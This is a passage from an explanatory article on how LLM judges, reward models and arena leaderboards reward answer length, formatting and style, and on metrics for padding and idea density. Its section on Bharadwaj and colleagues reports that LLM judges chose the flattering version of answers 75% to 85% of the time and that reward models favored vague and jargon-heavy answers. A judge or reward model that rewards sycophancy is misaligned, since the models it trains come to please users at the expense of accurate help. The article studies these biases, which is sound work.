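| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Enhanced | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Hu and colleagues argue that the gap between 10.8 and 35.2 shows the length-controlled score is unreliable. This seems unfair, because the people in the first column compared answers of different lengths, and the length-controlled score is a prediction about answers of equal length. The people who saw matched references are a better check. The length-controlled score is within six points of their scores for the concise and detailed answers but more than nine points below their score for the enhanced ones. People still liked those answers better at similar length, so the correction may have removed some credit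 for quality. However, a reference that GPT-4 wrote to reach 600 words may itself be padded, which would make it easier to beat.

Matching is also only approximate. A 40-word answer and a 190-word answer fall in the same band, which might be why concise answers still lost 70% of their matched comparisons.

AdapAlpaca can help check whether training has improved a model or only lengthened its answers. Hu and colleagues tested three sizes of TÜLU 2, an open model, before and after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The largest model's average answer grew from 184 words to 267. Its win rate rose by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 on AdapAlpaca, so most of the gain remained. The smallest model's win rate rose by 4.7 points on AlpacaEval and by 3.2 on AdapAlpaca.

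### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. Models face different opponents, so a simple win rate would favor those that faced weaker ones. The Arena therefore uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each model a strength and sets the log odds that model A beats model B equal to A's strength minus B's.

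LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the Arena's operators added four style features to this formula in August 2024: an answer's length in tokens (the pieces of words that models process) and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, they divided the difference between the two answers by their sum, then put the results on a common scale. Dividing by the sum makes a difference of 20 tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The regression then estimates one coefficient per feature, shared by all models, together with the models' strengths, which are the style-controlled ratings.

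Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. An answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win about 56% of the time if the two models were otherwise equal. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain lists and the coefficient then included some of the effect of length.

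Several small models lost their high rankings. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second to a tie for first.

The site, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, still uses style control in 2026 and publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without it. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and to how positive an answer sounds. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking went back to uncorrected ratings by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 Arena used the same regression to correct for two more biases in a new source of votes, one toward the model on the left and one toward models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation.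 A rival ranking, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, controls for length, formatting and loading time. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) notes that AlpacaEval's official leaderboard still uses the length-controlled win rate.

In *RSI Arena* (2026), a small study with 795 votes on ten models, lists and bold had larger coefficients (0.29 and 0.22) than length (0.17). Style control reduced the gap between the best and worst models from 365 rating points to 208. But the correlation between the length of a model's answers and its rating fell only from 0.78 to 0.72. Either the regression missed part of the effect of length, or the models that wrote more were also better.

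### When length comes from having more to say

The main objection to these corrections is that a good answer is often longer because it contains more. The extended hospital answer, with its figures for routine and hard cases, is one example. LMSYS gave another, in which working through a reasoning problem step by step makes an answer both longer and better.

Substance and padding both make an answer longer. Judges like substance, but they may also like length for its own sake. The correction is supposed to remove only the effect of length itself on the verdict, but the regression doesn't include a measurement of each answer's substance. If a model has more to say about one question than another, its answer to the first will be longer and will also win more often, and the regression will attribute the extra wins to length.

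Suppose a judge cares only about the number of sound points, and each extra point adds 0.5 to the log odds. The baseline always makes two points in 200 words. A thoughtful model makes three, four or five points, also using 100 words for each.

| Extra points | Extra words | Log odds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 200 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 3 | 300 | 1.5 | 82% |

The model wins 72% of the time on average. A simplified regression, without the tanh, would fit these results perfectly with a coefficient of 0.5 per extra 100 words and no general advantage for the model. Setting the length term to zero therefore gives a corrected win rate of 50%. The correction removes the model's entire advantage, even though the judge had no length bias.

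A second model could make the same two points as the baseline and add 100, 200 or 300 words of padding, with a judge who cares only about length. The lengths and verdicts could be the same as in the table, but the first column would be all zeros. The corrected win rate would again be 50%, which is the right result in this case. No regression on length and verdicts alone can distinguish the two cases, however many votes it uses.

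In a sense, 50% is correct for the thoughtful model too. If an editor had cut its answers to 200 words, they would have contained two points, like the baseline's. But "the same answer, but shorter" can mean an answer with less padding or one with fewer ideas. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* that measuring length by counting words mixes necessary content with excess unless there is a minimal sufficient answer to compare with.

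Real votes presumably fall between the two imaginary cases. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They estimated the effects of formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure together. An answer longer by one standard deviation had 8% higher odds of winning. In a separate analysis, the figure was 45% among shorter answers and 6% among longer ones. We would expect this difference if extra words often supply something missing from a short answer but rarely improve a long one, but also if judges were simply impressed by length up to a point.

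Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Turning on the live leaderboard's own style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more plausible, but Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this is because of what people already believe about the models.

They therefore compared the rankings with tests of ability that do not depend on votes. The rank correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven tests, and the full adjustment lowered it with six. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. The Epoch comparison also did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium. Still, if style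 control mainly removed bias, one would expect the correlations to rise.

The AlpacaEval result suggests the opposite, but it came from correcting an LLM judge's bias and comparing its rankings with human votes. A correction could bring GPT-4's ranking closer to people's without bringing people's rankings closer to the truth. Both LMSYS and Zilinskas and colleagues say that experiments are needed to settle the question, and the obvious one is to rewrite an answer at a different length while keeping its content fixed.

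### A fairer ranking, but not a measure of insight

Correcting scores for length makes rankings fairer when some models pad their answers, because a developer gains much less by asking a model to write more. It also helps check whether padding explains a surprising result. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, three judges preferred a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters to one with 235 billion. The smaller model wrote longer answers, but it still won after length control.

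The correction adjusts a model's average but leaves each verdict unchanged, so it cannot identify the more insightful of two answers. If the judge preferred the padded hospital answer to the brief one, that verdict stays in the data. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings together, because the difference between them shows how much a model's rank depends on presentation, though not which rank is correct.

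A correction for length and formatting also leaves the judge's other preferences in place. On Compar:IA, answers with vocabulary one standard deviation more varied had 17% higher odds of winning, twice the figure for length. Varied vocabulary may reflect precise technical terms, or it may sway voters much as BABEL's rare words raised its e-rater scores. The correction can even raise the score of short pseudo-profound text, like the hospital answer about mastery and mortality, because it removes a penalty for brevity.

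## Rewriting an answer to see what a judge responds to

Suppose a judge compares the brief hospital answer with a version that spreads the same two points over eighty words. If the judge reliably prefers the longer version, the wording must be the reason, because the content is the same. The longer version is a *counterfactual*, the answer as it would have been with one feature changed. Many such pairs show how strongly a judge responds to that feature, which ordinary votes cannot do.

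The reason is easiest to see in the Bradley–Terry model. Let θ be the quality of an answer's content and *c* the bonus that a judge gives to elaborate wording. If two answers have different content, their unknown qualities can absorb any value of *c*. If they are two versions of one answer, θ cancels:

log odds that the elaborate version wins = (θ + c) − θ = c

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* on 48 sets of verdicts about answers written both tersely and elaborately. When they treated every version as a separate answer, the verdicts contained no information about *c*, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons. They could estimate *c* once they specified which versions belonged to the same answer.

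### Why researchers rewrite twice

Language models can produce these pairs easily, but they often change more than they should. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with film reviews. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then told GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's reward model score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, which could make it seem that opening with a vowel lowers the score.

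They solved this by having GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to restore the vowel. This third version had no typos either, and it also scored −5.6. Comparing only the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. The method works if the rewriter makes the same kinds of unwanted change in both directions, and if those changes affect the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present.

Reber and colleagues applied the method to real reward models and found that length had a much smaller effect than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. They concluded that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons.

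### Five features, each exaggerated and removed

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to test five features that are common in machine prose:

- length
- structure, mainly lists
- jargon
- sycophancy, meaning flattering agreement with the user
- vagueness, meaning many general claims in place of a few specific ones

GPT-4o answered 100 queries for each feature, rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to reduce it. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy queries expressed an opinion, and the vagueness queries were mostly research questions about language processing, which call for specific answers.

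One sample pair from Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrates vagueness. The specific version begins, "Regular exercise reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk." The vague one reads, "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." The vague sentence makes more claims, but they are so general that they are hard to get wrong. The researchers suggest that raters may therefore penalize such statements less.

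They calculated two figures for each feature. Let mᵢ be 1 if the model prefers the exaggerated version in pair *i* and 0 otherwise, and let hᵢ be the same for the majority of three human judges. Then, over N pairs:

skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Skew is how often the model picks the exaggerated version, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with people. A model can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them on every pair. If the model prefers the longer version in only the first two of four pairs, and people prefer it in only the last two, both have a skew of 50% but the miscalibration is 100%.

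### Where models and people disagreed

The researchers tested three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and four reward models trained on Skywork preference data. On average, the reward models' preferences conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. For jargon and vagueness, they conflicted in more than half of the pairs.

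Surprisingly, the reward models did not strongly favor jargon. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, but people chose it only 20.9% of the time. Always choosing the plainer version would have differed from people's choices in only 20.9% of pairs.

The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the vaguer version about 61% of the time. They chose the structured version most often, at 89.5%, but people chose it about as often and the miscalibration was only about 15%, so a strong preference for a feature is not necessarily a bias. The LLM judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split.

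Bharadwaj and colleagues then correlated the amount of each feature with the preferences of people and of a reward model. Across the five features, the average correlation was −0.12 for people, a mild dislike of the exaggerated features, and +0.36 for the reward model, a moderate preference for them.

The training data may explain part of this. In 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, when only one answer contained jargon, people preferred that answer 54.4% of the time. Technical terms often accompany expertise in ordinary answers, so people may choose answers for their expertise while the reward model learns to give higher scores for the terms. Retraining on pairs in which the exaggerated version loses reduced the conflicts over jargon and vagueness.

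The human verdicts are an unreliable standard, at least for length. The reported agreement rate counts a two-to-one vote as two-thirds agreement, so it cannot fall below 66.7%, and three people voting at random would average 75%. The rate for length was 71.9%, so the three judges were unanimous on only 14 of 89 pairs. Some of the miscalibration must come from noise in the human votes, although people's overall preference for the shorter versions is too large to be chance. Agreement was higher for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the judges there were three of the researchers, who knew what the vague versions were meant to show.

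### Whether verbosity bias has faded

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how much LLM judges still favor long answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on two sets of controlled pairs. The 50 *expansion* pairs each contained a short answer and an inflated version of it, averaging 64 and 178 words, and a fair judge should call a tie. The 25 *truncation* pairs each contained a full answer of about 485 words and the same answer cut to about 182, and a fair judge should prefer the full one.

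Soumik describes the longer answers in the expansion pairs as containing filler and those in the truncation pairs as "genuinely more complete". The two sets complement each other, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would do perfectly on truncation and fail on expansion. Still, it is hard to nearly triple a 64-word answer without adding anything useful, and Soumik says judges may have found some expansions more thorough.

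The expansion score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so a positive score means the judge tends to prefer the longer answer.

| Judge | Expansion score | Score in the paper's first version | Implied score, true expansions only | Correct on truncation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | −0.20 | +0.18 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | −0.24 | +0.12 | 100% |
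| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | −0.36 | −0.09 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.24 | −0.21 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | −0.76 | −0.65 | 100% |

Three judges favor longer answers and Claude slightly favors shorter ones, according to their expansion scores. Claude's score is too close to zero to mean much with 50 pairs, and it became positive (+0.06 and +0.14) under two more elaborate prompts.

A larger problem with these scores is that in 16 of the 50 pairs, the version that was supposed to be expanded came out shorter than the original. The first version of the paper did not account for this and concluded that all five judges preferred concise answers. The revision scored each pair by actual length, and three of the five scores changed sign.

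The scores for Llama, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude each rose by exactly 0.64, the most that 16 pairs out of 50 can contribute. If the underlying verdicts were the same, these three judges chose the longer answer in all 16 pairs where the expansion failed. The fourth column, calculated on that assumption, gives the scores for the other 34 pairs. In those pairs, no judge clearly favored the longer answer, and Claude strongly favored the shorter one. The 16 failed expansions may have had other faults, such as breaking off early, so choosing the longer answer over them is not good evidence of bias.

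Norman and colleagues instead measured verbosity bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict on 2,391 ordinary pairs of answers from MT-Bench. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They suggested that verbosity bias has become a much smaller practical concern, but cautioned that they had used only one set of judging instructions.

The two papers' disagreement cannot be due to newer judges, because all five of Soumik's judges were among the 21. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 in one test and 0.0011 in the other. The tests measure different things. In ordinary pairs, a fair judge will favor longer answers if those answers happen to be better, and a biased judge may show no correlation with length if the longer answers happen to be worse.

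The MT-Bench correlations are also suspiciously small. With this many pairs, chance alone would typically produce correlations of up to about 0.02. Some correlation with length would also be expected, because the judges agreed with about 80% of the non-tied human votes, and Chen and colleagues could predict about two-thirds of MT-Bench's human votes from surface form alone. Showing each pair in both orders may have made the effect cancel out in the calculation, but this is only a guess.

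Other evidence from 2026 suggests that the bias persists in many judges. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, the judges' preference for longer answers was on average 4.7 percentage points stronger than people's on the same pairs, and Llama 3.3 70B's was 9.9 points stronger. When people called a pair a tie and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports verbosity bias in all five 2026 LLM judges it covers, although position bias had almost disappeared from them.

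Xu and colleagues found that judges differ widely in how much they reward empty elaboration. They built answers from a fixed number of true and false statements, then added an authoritative-sounding but empty clause to each statement in some answers. The estimated bonus for this elaboration was 1.78 in log odds for Llama 3.1 8B, enough to raise an even chance of winning to 86%. It was 0.98 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.14 for GPT-5.1 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8, though the last figure comes from a single set of 30 answers.

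The result also depends on the kind of padding. GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated answer in every pair with equal content, but it penalized answers padded with obvious filler. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 did not reward answers lengthened by pasting the same text three times. A test that uses crude filler could therefore miss a judge's bias toward plausible elaboration.

Reward models also vary in how they respond to length. For *One Bias After Another* (2026), researchers had a model rewrite solutions to school mathematics problems at two to three times the length. Four of the five reward models were better at picking the correct solution when it was the concise one. The fifth, an older model called DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise.

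Verbosity bias has probably shrunk in the strongest judges, but it has not disappeared. The near-zero correlations on MT-Bench are poor evidence that it is gone.

### What else a rewrite changes

A rewrite meant to change one feature of an answer usually changes others too. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example for length, the longer sentence about exercise adds that people should do it for at least 30 minutes a day and that it lowers cortisol. A judge who prefers this version may want the added information rather than the length. Their jargon example turns a remark about body weight into a claim about breaking down fat, which is more specific as well as more technical.

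Rewriting twice cancels changes that happen in both directions, such as correcting typos, but it does not solve this problem. A model tends to add details when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one, so the longer of the two versions that researchers compare has details that the shorter one lacks.

The vagueness prompts have the same weakness by design. One tells GPT-4o to mention a wider range of topics, and the other tells it to go deeper into the most relevant one. The vague version therefore covers more topics, so a reward model that prefers it may be rewarding breadth. One query asks how researchers have studied generating clarifying questions. A reader who wanted a survey of the field might reasonably want breadth too, though probably not a list of headings with little under them.

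Xu and colleagues built answers from a fixed set of statements, which gives much better control over content. But the answers don't look much like real ones, and defining quality as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones is crude, because an answer made of six true and obvious statements would get full marks.

Rewriting is harder to use for measuring substance. A researcher can lengthen the hospital answer and keep its insight, but can't remove the insight and keep the content fixed, because the insight is part of the content. The closest substitute is to compare the answer with an equally long one that is true but obvious. A judge unaffected by length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness might still fail to distinguish the two.

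## Measuring padding directly

The experiments so far detected padding indirectly, through its effect on a judge's verdict. Researchers can also measure it directly in the answer, by asking editors to mark it or by calculating a metric from the text.

### What editors call slop

The 19 experts in Shaib and colleagues' study defined "slop", a popular word for low-quality machine prose. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven factual errors, seven repetition, five low density and five verbosity. The researchers turned the definitions into a guide for professional copy-editors. The guide illustrates low density with a 33-word passage that begins "In today's fast-paced modern world of cutting-edge technology and innovation" and makes no point. It illustrates verbosity with a 36-word passage that means only "I enjoyed the coffee".

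After a pilot with five editors, the researchers merged the faults into seven groups. Three of the editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries. They said whether each text was slop, then highlighted the faulty passages and labeled the faults. All three read the same 55 texts, and the table shows how well they agreed on which faults a text contained.

| Group | Typical fault | Kappa | AC1 |
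|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Many words, little information | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Relevance | Text that does not serve the question | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Factuality | False or misleading claims | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Bias | One-sided claims, or no point of view where one is needed | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Structure | Repetition and formulas | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Coherence | Poor organization | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Tone | Unnatural, wordy or needlessly complex language | 0.01 | 0.24 |

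The editors agreed better about where the faults were, with an overlap of 0.64 to 0.80 between two editors' highlighting, whatever faults they named. But they barely agreed on whether a whole text was slop, with kappas from −0.12 to 0.11. They labeled 36% of texts as slop, which is too many to support Shaib and colleagues' explanation that the kappas look poor because slop was rare. AC1 was also low, at 0.07 to 0.21, which at that rate of labeling means that two editors agreed on only about 50% to 57% of the texts.

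The overlap figures are probably too high, because the calculation counts text as perfect agreement when neither editor marked it. One editor highlighted only about 50 tokens in an average article of 871 words, so a lot of text must have been unmarked.

The AC1 of 0.55 for density is also less impressive than it seems. It comes mostly from one pair of editors, who had an AC1 of 0.94, while the other two pairs had 0.23 and 0.30. The first pair rarely marked a density problem. Their figures are what we would get if they had flagged four of the 55 texts between them and agreed on one. The third editor found density problems in about half the texts.

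An editor who calls a whole text slop has to weigh its different faults and decide how many are too many. The editors evidently did this differently, and one of them highlighted more than three times as many passages per article as another. It therefore seems better to ask raters which sentences could be cut and calculate a score from their marks than to ask for an overall verdict. Raters also need to agree in advance on how minor a fault is worth marking. In the pilot, most disagreements were about labeling strategy and terminology rather than the passages themselves. Researchers might measure insight in the same way, by asking raters to mark the sentence that changed how they understood the question and checking whether they chose the same one.

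### What predicted the verdict, and how models did

The editors more often judged a text to be slop when it had more highlighted passages (a correlation of 0.63). All seven groups of faults predicted the verdict, and relevance, density and tone predicted it best. In the search answers, factual errors and poor structure predicted it best, perhaps because answers of about 55 words leave little room for padding. Density predicted the verdicts of two editors, but no fault reliably predicted the third editor's. Since the editors gave their verdicts first, some may have looked harder for faults in texts they had already called slop.

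Three language models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, received the same guide and judged whether texts were slop. Their kappas with the editors were between −0.01 and 0.03. This is weak evidence that the models were bad at the task, because the editors agreed with each other hardly any better. Stronger evidence is that the models called only 3% to 8% of texts slop, while the editors called about a third slop.

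The models also highlighted different passages from the editors. Only 14% of the text GPT-5 marked matched the editors' markings, and it found 11% of what they had marked. Qwen-7B, a much smaller model, reached 32% and 30% on the same measures after training on examples. GPT-5's results also depended heavily on the question. When asked about one fault at a time, it found density problems in every news article, while the editors found them in about a third.

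Simple statistics did slightly better than chance at identifying slop. Shaib and colleagues trained classifiers on features such as sentence structure, vocabulary and the density measures described below. The best classifier scored a slop text higher than an acceptable one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It used only features of sentence structure, so adding the density measures did not help.

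### Counting ideas

*Propositional idea density* is the number of ideas in a text divided by the number of words. *Automatic measurement of propositional idea density from part-of-speech tagging* (Brown, Snodgrass and colleagues, 2008) describes CPIDR, a program that calculates it from each word's part of speech. CPIDR counts roughly every verb, adjective, adverb, preposition and conjunction as an idea, then adjusts the total. For example, it does not count "a" or "the", and it counts "may have been singing" as one idea. "The old gray mare has a very large nose" contains five ideas in nine words: the mare has a nose, she is old, she is gray, the nose is large, and it is very large.

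Counting by hand with the published rules gives roughly these densities for the hospital answers:

| Text | Ideas | Words | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief: "Better surgeons get sicker patients" | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Padded: "This is a fascinating question with many dimensions." | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Padded: the 33-word sentence about skilled surgeons | 20 | 33 | 0.61 |
| Deep-sounding: "Mastery and mortality are two faces of one threshold." | 5 | 9 | 0.56 |

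The measure correctly gives the empty opening the lowest score. But the 33-word sentence scores as well as the five words that make the same point, because the measure counts "whose state of health is the most serious" as several ideas and "sicker" as one. The meaningless sentence also scores well because it has the grammar of an assertion.

Another weakness is that repeating the whole brief answer would not change its idea density, because the ideas and words would both double. *CPIDR 5.1 User Manual* (Covington, 2012) describes an optional "speech mode" that does not count most repetitions as new ideas. Low idea density is associated with a higher risk of Alzheimer's disease, and people with the disease often repeat ideas. Sirts, Piguet and Johnson (2017), in *Idea density for predicting Alzheimer's disease from transcribed speech*, therefore developed a version of the measure that can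 exclude repeated ideas.

Brown and colleagues compared CPIDR's counts of the ideas in 80 speech samples with counts made by people. The correlation was 0.97, higher than the 0.82 among the human raters. But both counts rise with the length of the sample, so length probably explains part of the correlation. The raters also did not judge whether the ideas were worth stating. In *A machine learning approach to predicting psychosis using semantic density*, idea density had almost no correlation (0.05) with a separate measure of how much meaning people's speech contained.

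### Two measures called entropy

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The *surprisal* of the token that comes next is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. *Token entropy* is the average surprisal of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Shaib and colleagues used GPT-2 to calculate the mean token entropy of each text.

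The padded hospital answer includes the sentence "It is therefore important to look at the whole picture". GPT-2 might give "picture" a probability of 1/2, or 1 bit of surprisal. After "Better surgeons get", it might give "sicker" a probability of 1/1,024, or 10 bits. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why low surprisal might be a sign of padding. High surprisal doesn't guarantee insight, however, because the last word of "death, too, finds its fullest voice" could easily have 10 bits as well.

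Shaib and colleagues write that a higher mean token entropy indicates lower information density and can be a sign of slop, but Hu and colleagues, in their work on length bias, treat higher entropy as more information. The usual definition supports Hu and colleagues. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher et al., 2022) defines the information in a text as its negative log probability, so less predictable text conveys more. Shaib and colleagues do not explain their reading. They may have been thinking of rambling text, which is hard to predict, or they may have made a mistake. A mistake here would not have affected their classifiers, which learn from the data whether a high value is good or bad.

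The two groups also calculated different quantities. Hu and colleagues call theirs conditional entropy, but they cite a method that does not use the probabilities of words at all. Wei, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-eRank*, describe the method. A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The researchers subtract the average vector, scale the results to the same length and compute their covariance matrix, which records how the vectors are spread out. The *matrix entropy* is

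H = −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix, the shares of the spread that lie in each direction. If all the vectors lie along one line, H is 0. If they are spread evenly over four directions, H is log 4. Matrix entropy therefore measures how varied the tokens' representations are, and Hu and colleagues found that it grows as answers get longer. It is closer to an amount of information than to a density.

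If someone pastes the brief hospital answer three times, matrix entropy should hardly change, because three copies of the same vectors have the same spread as one. Hu and colleagues report that copying left their measure unchanged. Mean token entropy should fall, because GPT-2 can predict the second and third copies from the first. By Shaib and colleagues' interpretation, the pasted answer would therefore be denser than the original.

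Neither quantity measures substance. Unrelated details can keep an answer's matrix entropy as high as an ordinary answer's, as they did in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Wei and colleagues used the measure to compare models on the same text and did not design it to compare answers. They interpreted the lower entropy of trained models as a sign that training removes redundant information.

Meister and colleagues compared the predictability of stories and news summaries with human ratings. People tended to give higher ratings to texts whose information was close to the expected amount under the model, and the worst-rated stories usually had much less. This held after the researchers adjusted for length. Very predictable text is dull and very unpredictable text is hard to follow, so neither more nor less predictability is better in general. Also, the story ratings were for fluency and naturalness,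 which a routine answer can have plenty of.

### Comparing an answer with a minimal one

YapBench, a benchmark by Borisov and colleagues, measures how much longer an answer is than a *minimal sufficient answer*, the shortest one that is still correct and clear. If L is the length of the model's answer in characters and B is the length of the minimal one, then

YapScore = max(0, L − B)

The benchmark's 304 prompts all call for short answers. They are simple factual questions, requests for one line of code, and unclear messages such as "42", for which a model should ask what the user wants. For "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" the minimal answer is "Jupiter", and anything more adds to the score.

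If "Better surgeons get sicker patients." is the minimal version of the padded answer's 33-word sentence, B is 36 characters, L is 185 and the YapScore is 149. Unlike idea density, this measure penalizes the verbose sentence. But the whole deep-sounding answer would get a perfect score of zero, because it is shorter than the brief answer and YapBench does not check correctness. The useful figures for hospitals A and B would count entirely as excess.

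Among 76 models, the typical excess ranged from 23 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1,427 for GLM-4.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023 and is far less capable than many of the models with longer excess. Borisov and colleagues do not report how well the scores match human ratings. They settled the minimal answers by internal review, and rewrote or removed prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing. That works for questions about planets, but for an open question reviewers would first have to agree on which points matter, which is most of the problem of judging substance.

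### Shortening an answer and counting what remains

Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, avoid the need for a minimal answer by having a language model shorten the answer in three ways. It writes a summary in new words, selects the most relevant original sentences, and deletes every word it can without changing the meaning. If the answer has n words and the three versions have a, e and w words, the score is

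ConCISE = (a + e + w) / 3n

The paper describes a, e and w as the numbers of words removed, which would make a high score a sign of padding. But its scores rise with human ratings of conciseness, so a, e and w are presumably the numbers of words that remain.

A model could summarize the 33-word sentence as "Better surgeons get sicker patients", which has 5 words. Selecting sentences would keep all 33 words, because there is only one sentence. Deleting words might leave "surgeons who possess skill frequently end up operating on patients whose health is most serious", which has 15. The score is (5 + 33 + 15) / (3 × 33), or 0.54. The five-word version would score 1 if the model could not shorten it further.

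Selecting sentences removes pure padding, such as the remark about a fascinating question, and summarizing in new words also removes wordiness. The deep-sounding answer has no meaning to preserve, so the model might keep nearly every word and give the answer a high score.

Ghafari and colleagues tested ConCISE on answers based on 50 Wikipedia pages and on versions that GPT-4o had padded. Its rank correlation with three people's ratings of conciseness was between 0.47 and 0.63, depending on the model that did the shortening. It matched people's judgments of which of two answers was more concise 90% to 94% of the time. But GPT-4o had been told to make the padded versions notably longer without adding facts, so always choosing the shorter answer might have worked as well. The paper does not report that comparison.

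ConCISE reports that when GPT was asked directly which answer was more concise, its choice matched people's only 39% of the time, and its direct ratings had a correlation of −0.11 with people's ratings. A result worse than guessing on such an easy task suggests a problem with the test, so these figures are not good evidence that ConCISE is better than a well-prompted judge.

Ghafari and colleagues also caution that what counts as essential depends on the setting. A legal disclosure in financial advice may look redundant but still be necessary. Similarly, a model that keeps only the core meaning of the extended hospital answer might delete its figures.

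### Short and trivial

Someone could also answer the hospital question with "More of its patients die," which is true but only restates the question. An editor could not delete any of it, and its idea density is 0.80, higher than that of any sentence in the table. It has no excess over the brief answer, and ConCISE would probably give it a top score. "Better surgeons get sicker patients" is just as short and explains the death rate, but none of these measures would rank it higher.

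## Scoring an idea's originality apart from its elaboration

A measure has to score the idea itself to rank "Better surgeons get sicker patients" above "More of its patients die". Psychologists have scored ideas for decades with the *Alternate Uses Task*, in which people think of as many unusual uses as they can for an object such as a brick or a fork, usually within a few minutes. Most answers are a phrase or a sentence, which makes it easier than with an essay to see whether a scorer is responding to the idea or to the words around it.

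Suppose someone suggests using a fork as a comb, as a hairpin, and as a bridge in an anthill so that ants can cross from one side to the other. *Fluency* is the number of ideas, here three. *Flexibility* is the number of categories they fall into, here two, since combs and hairpins are both for hair. *Elaboration* is the amount of detail, and only the third idea has much. Trained raters usually score each idea's *originality* from 1 to 5, considering how uncommon it is among all the answers, how remote it is from ordinary thinking about the object, and how clever it is.

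The anthill idea, which came from a real participant, shows why originality and elaboration are hard to separate. The ants are a detail, but if you remove them, the idea is only "bridge".

### From word distance to trained scorers

Rating thousands of answers by hand is slow. One way to automate it is *semantic distance*, which represents the object and the answer as vectors, based on how words occur together in large collections of text, and measures the angle between them:

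semantic distance = 1 − cos(angle)

*The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of using a shovel to "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase". The angle between "shovel" and this answer is 68 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.37, so the distance is 1 − 0.37 = 0.63.

Semantic distance tracks human ratings of single answers only modestly. *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* (Saretzki, Knopf and colleagues, 2025) cites data from 12 languages, in which the correlations ranged from 0.23 for Hebrew to 0.52 for English. One reason is that distance measures how remote an answer is but not how clever it is. An unrelated word that suggests no use for a shovel would also be far from "shovel". Correlations are stronger for a person's average than for single answers, presumably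 because some of the errors cancel out.

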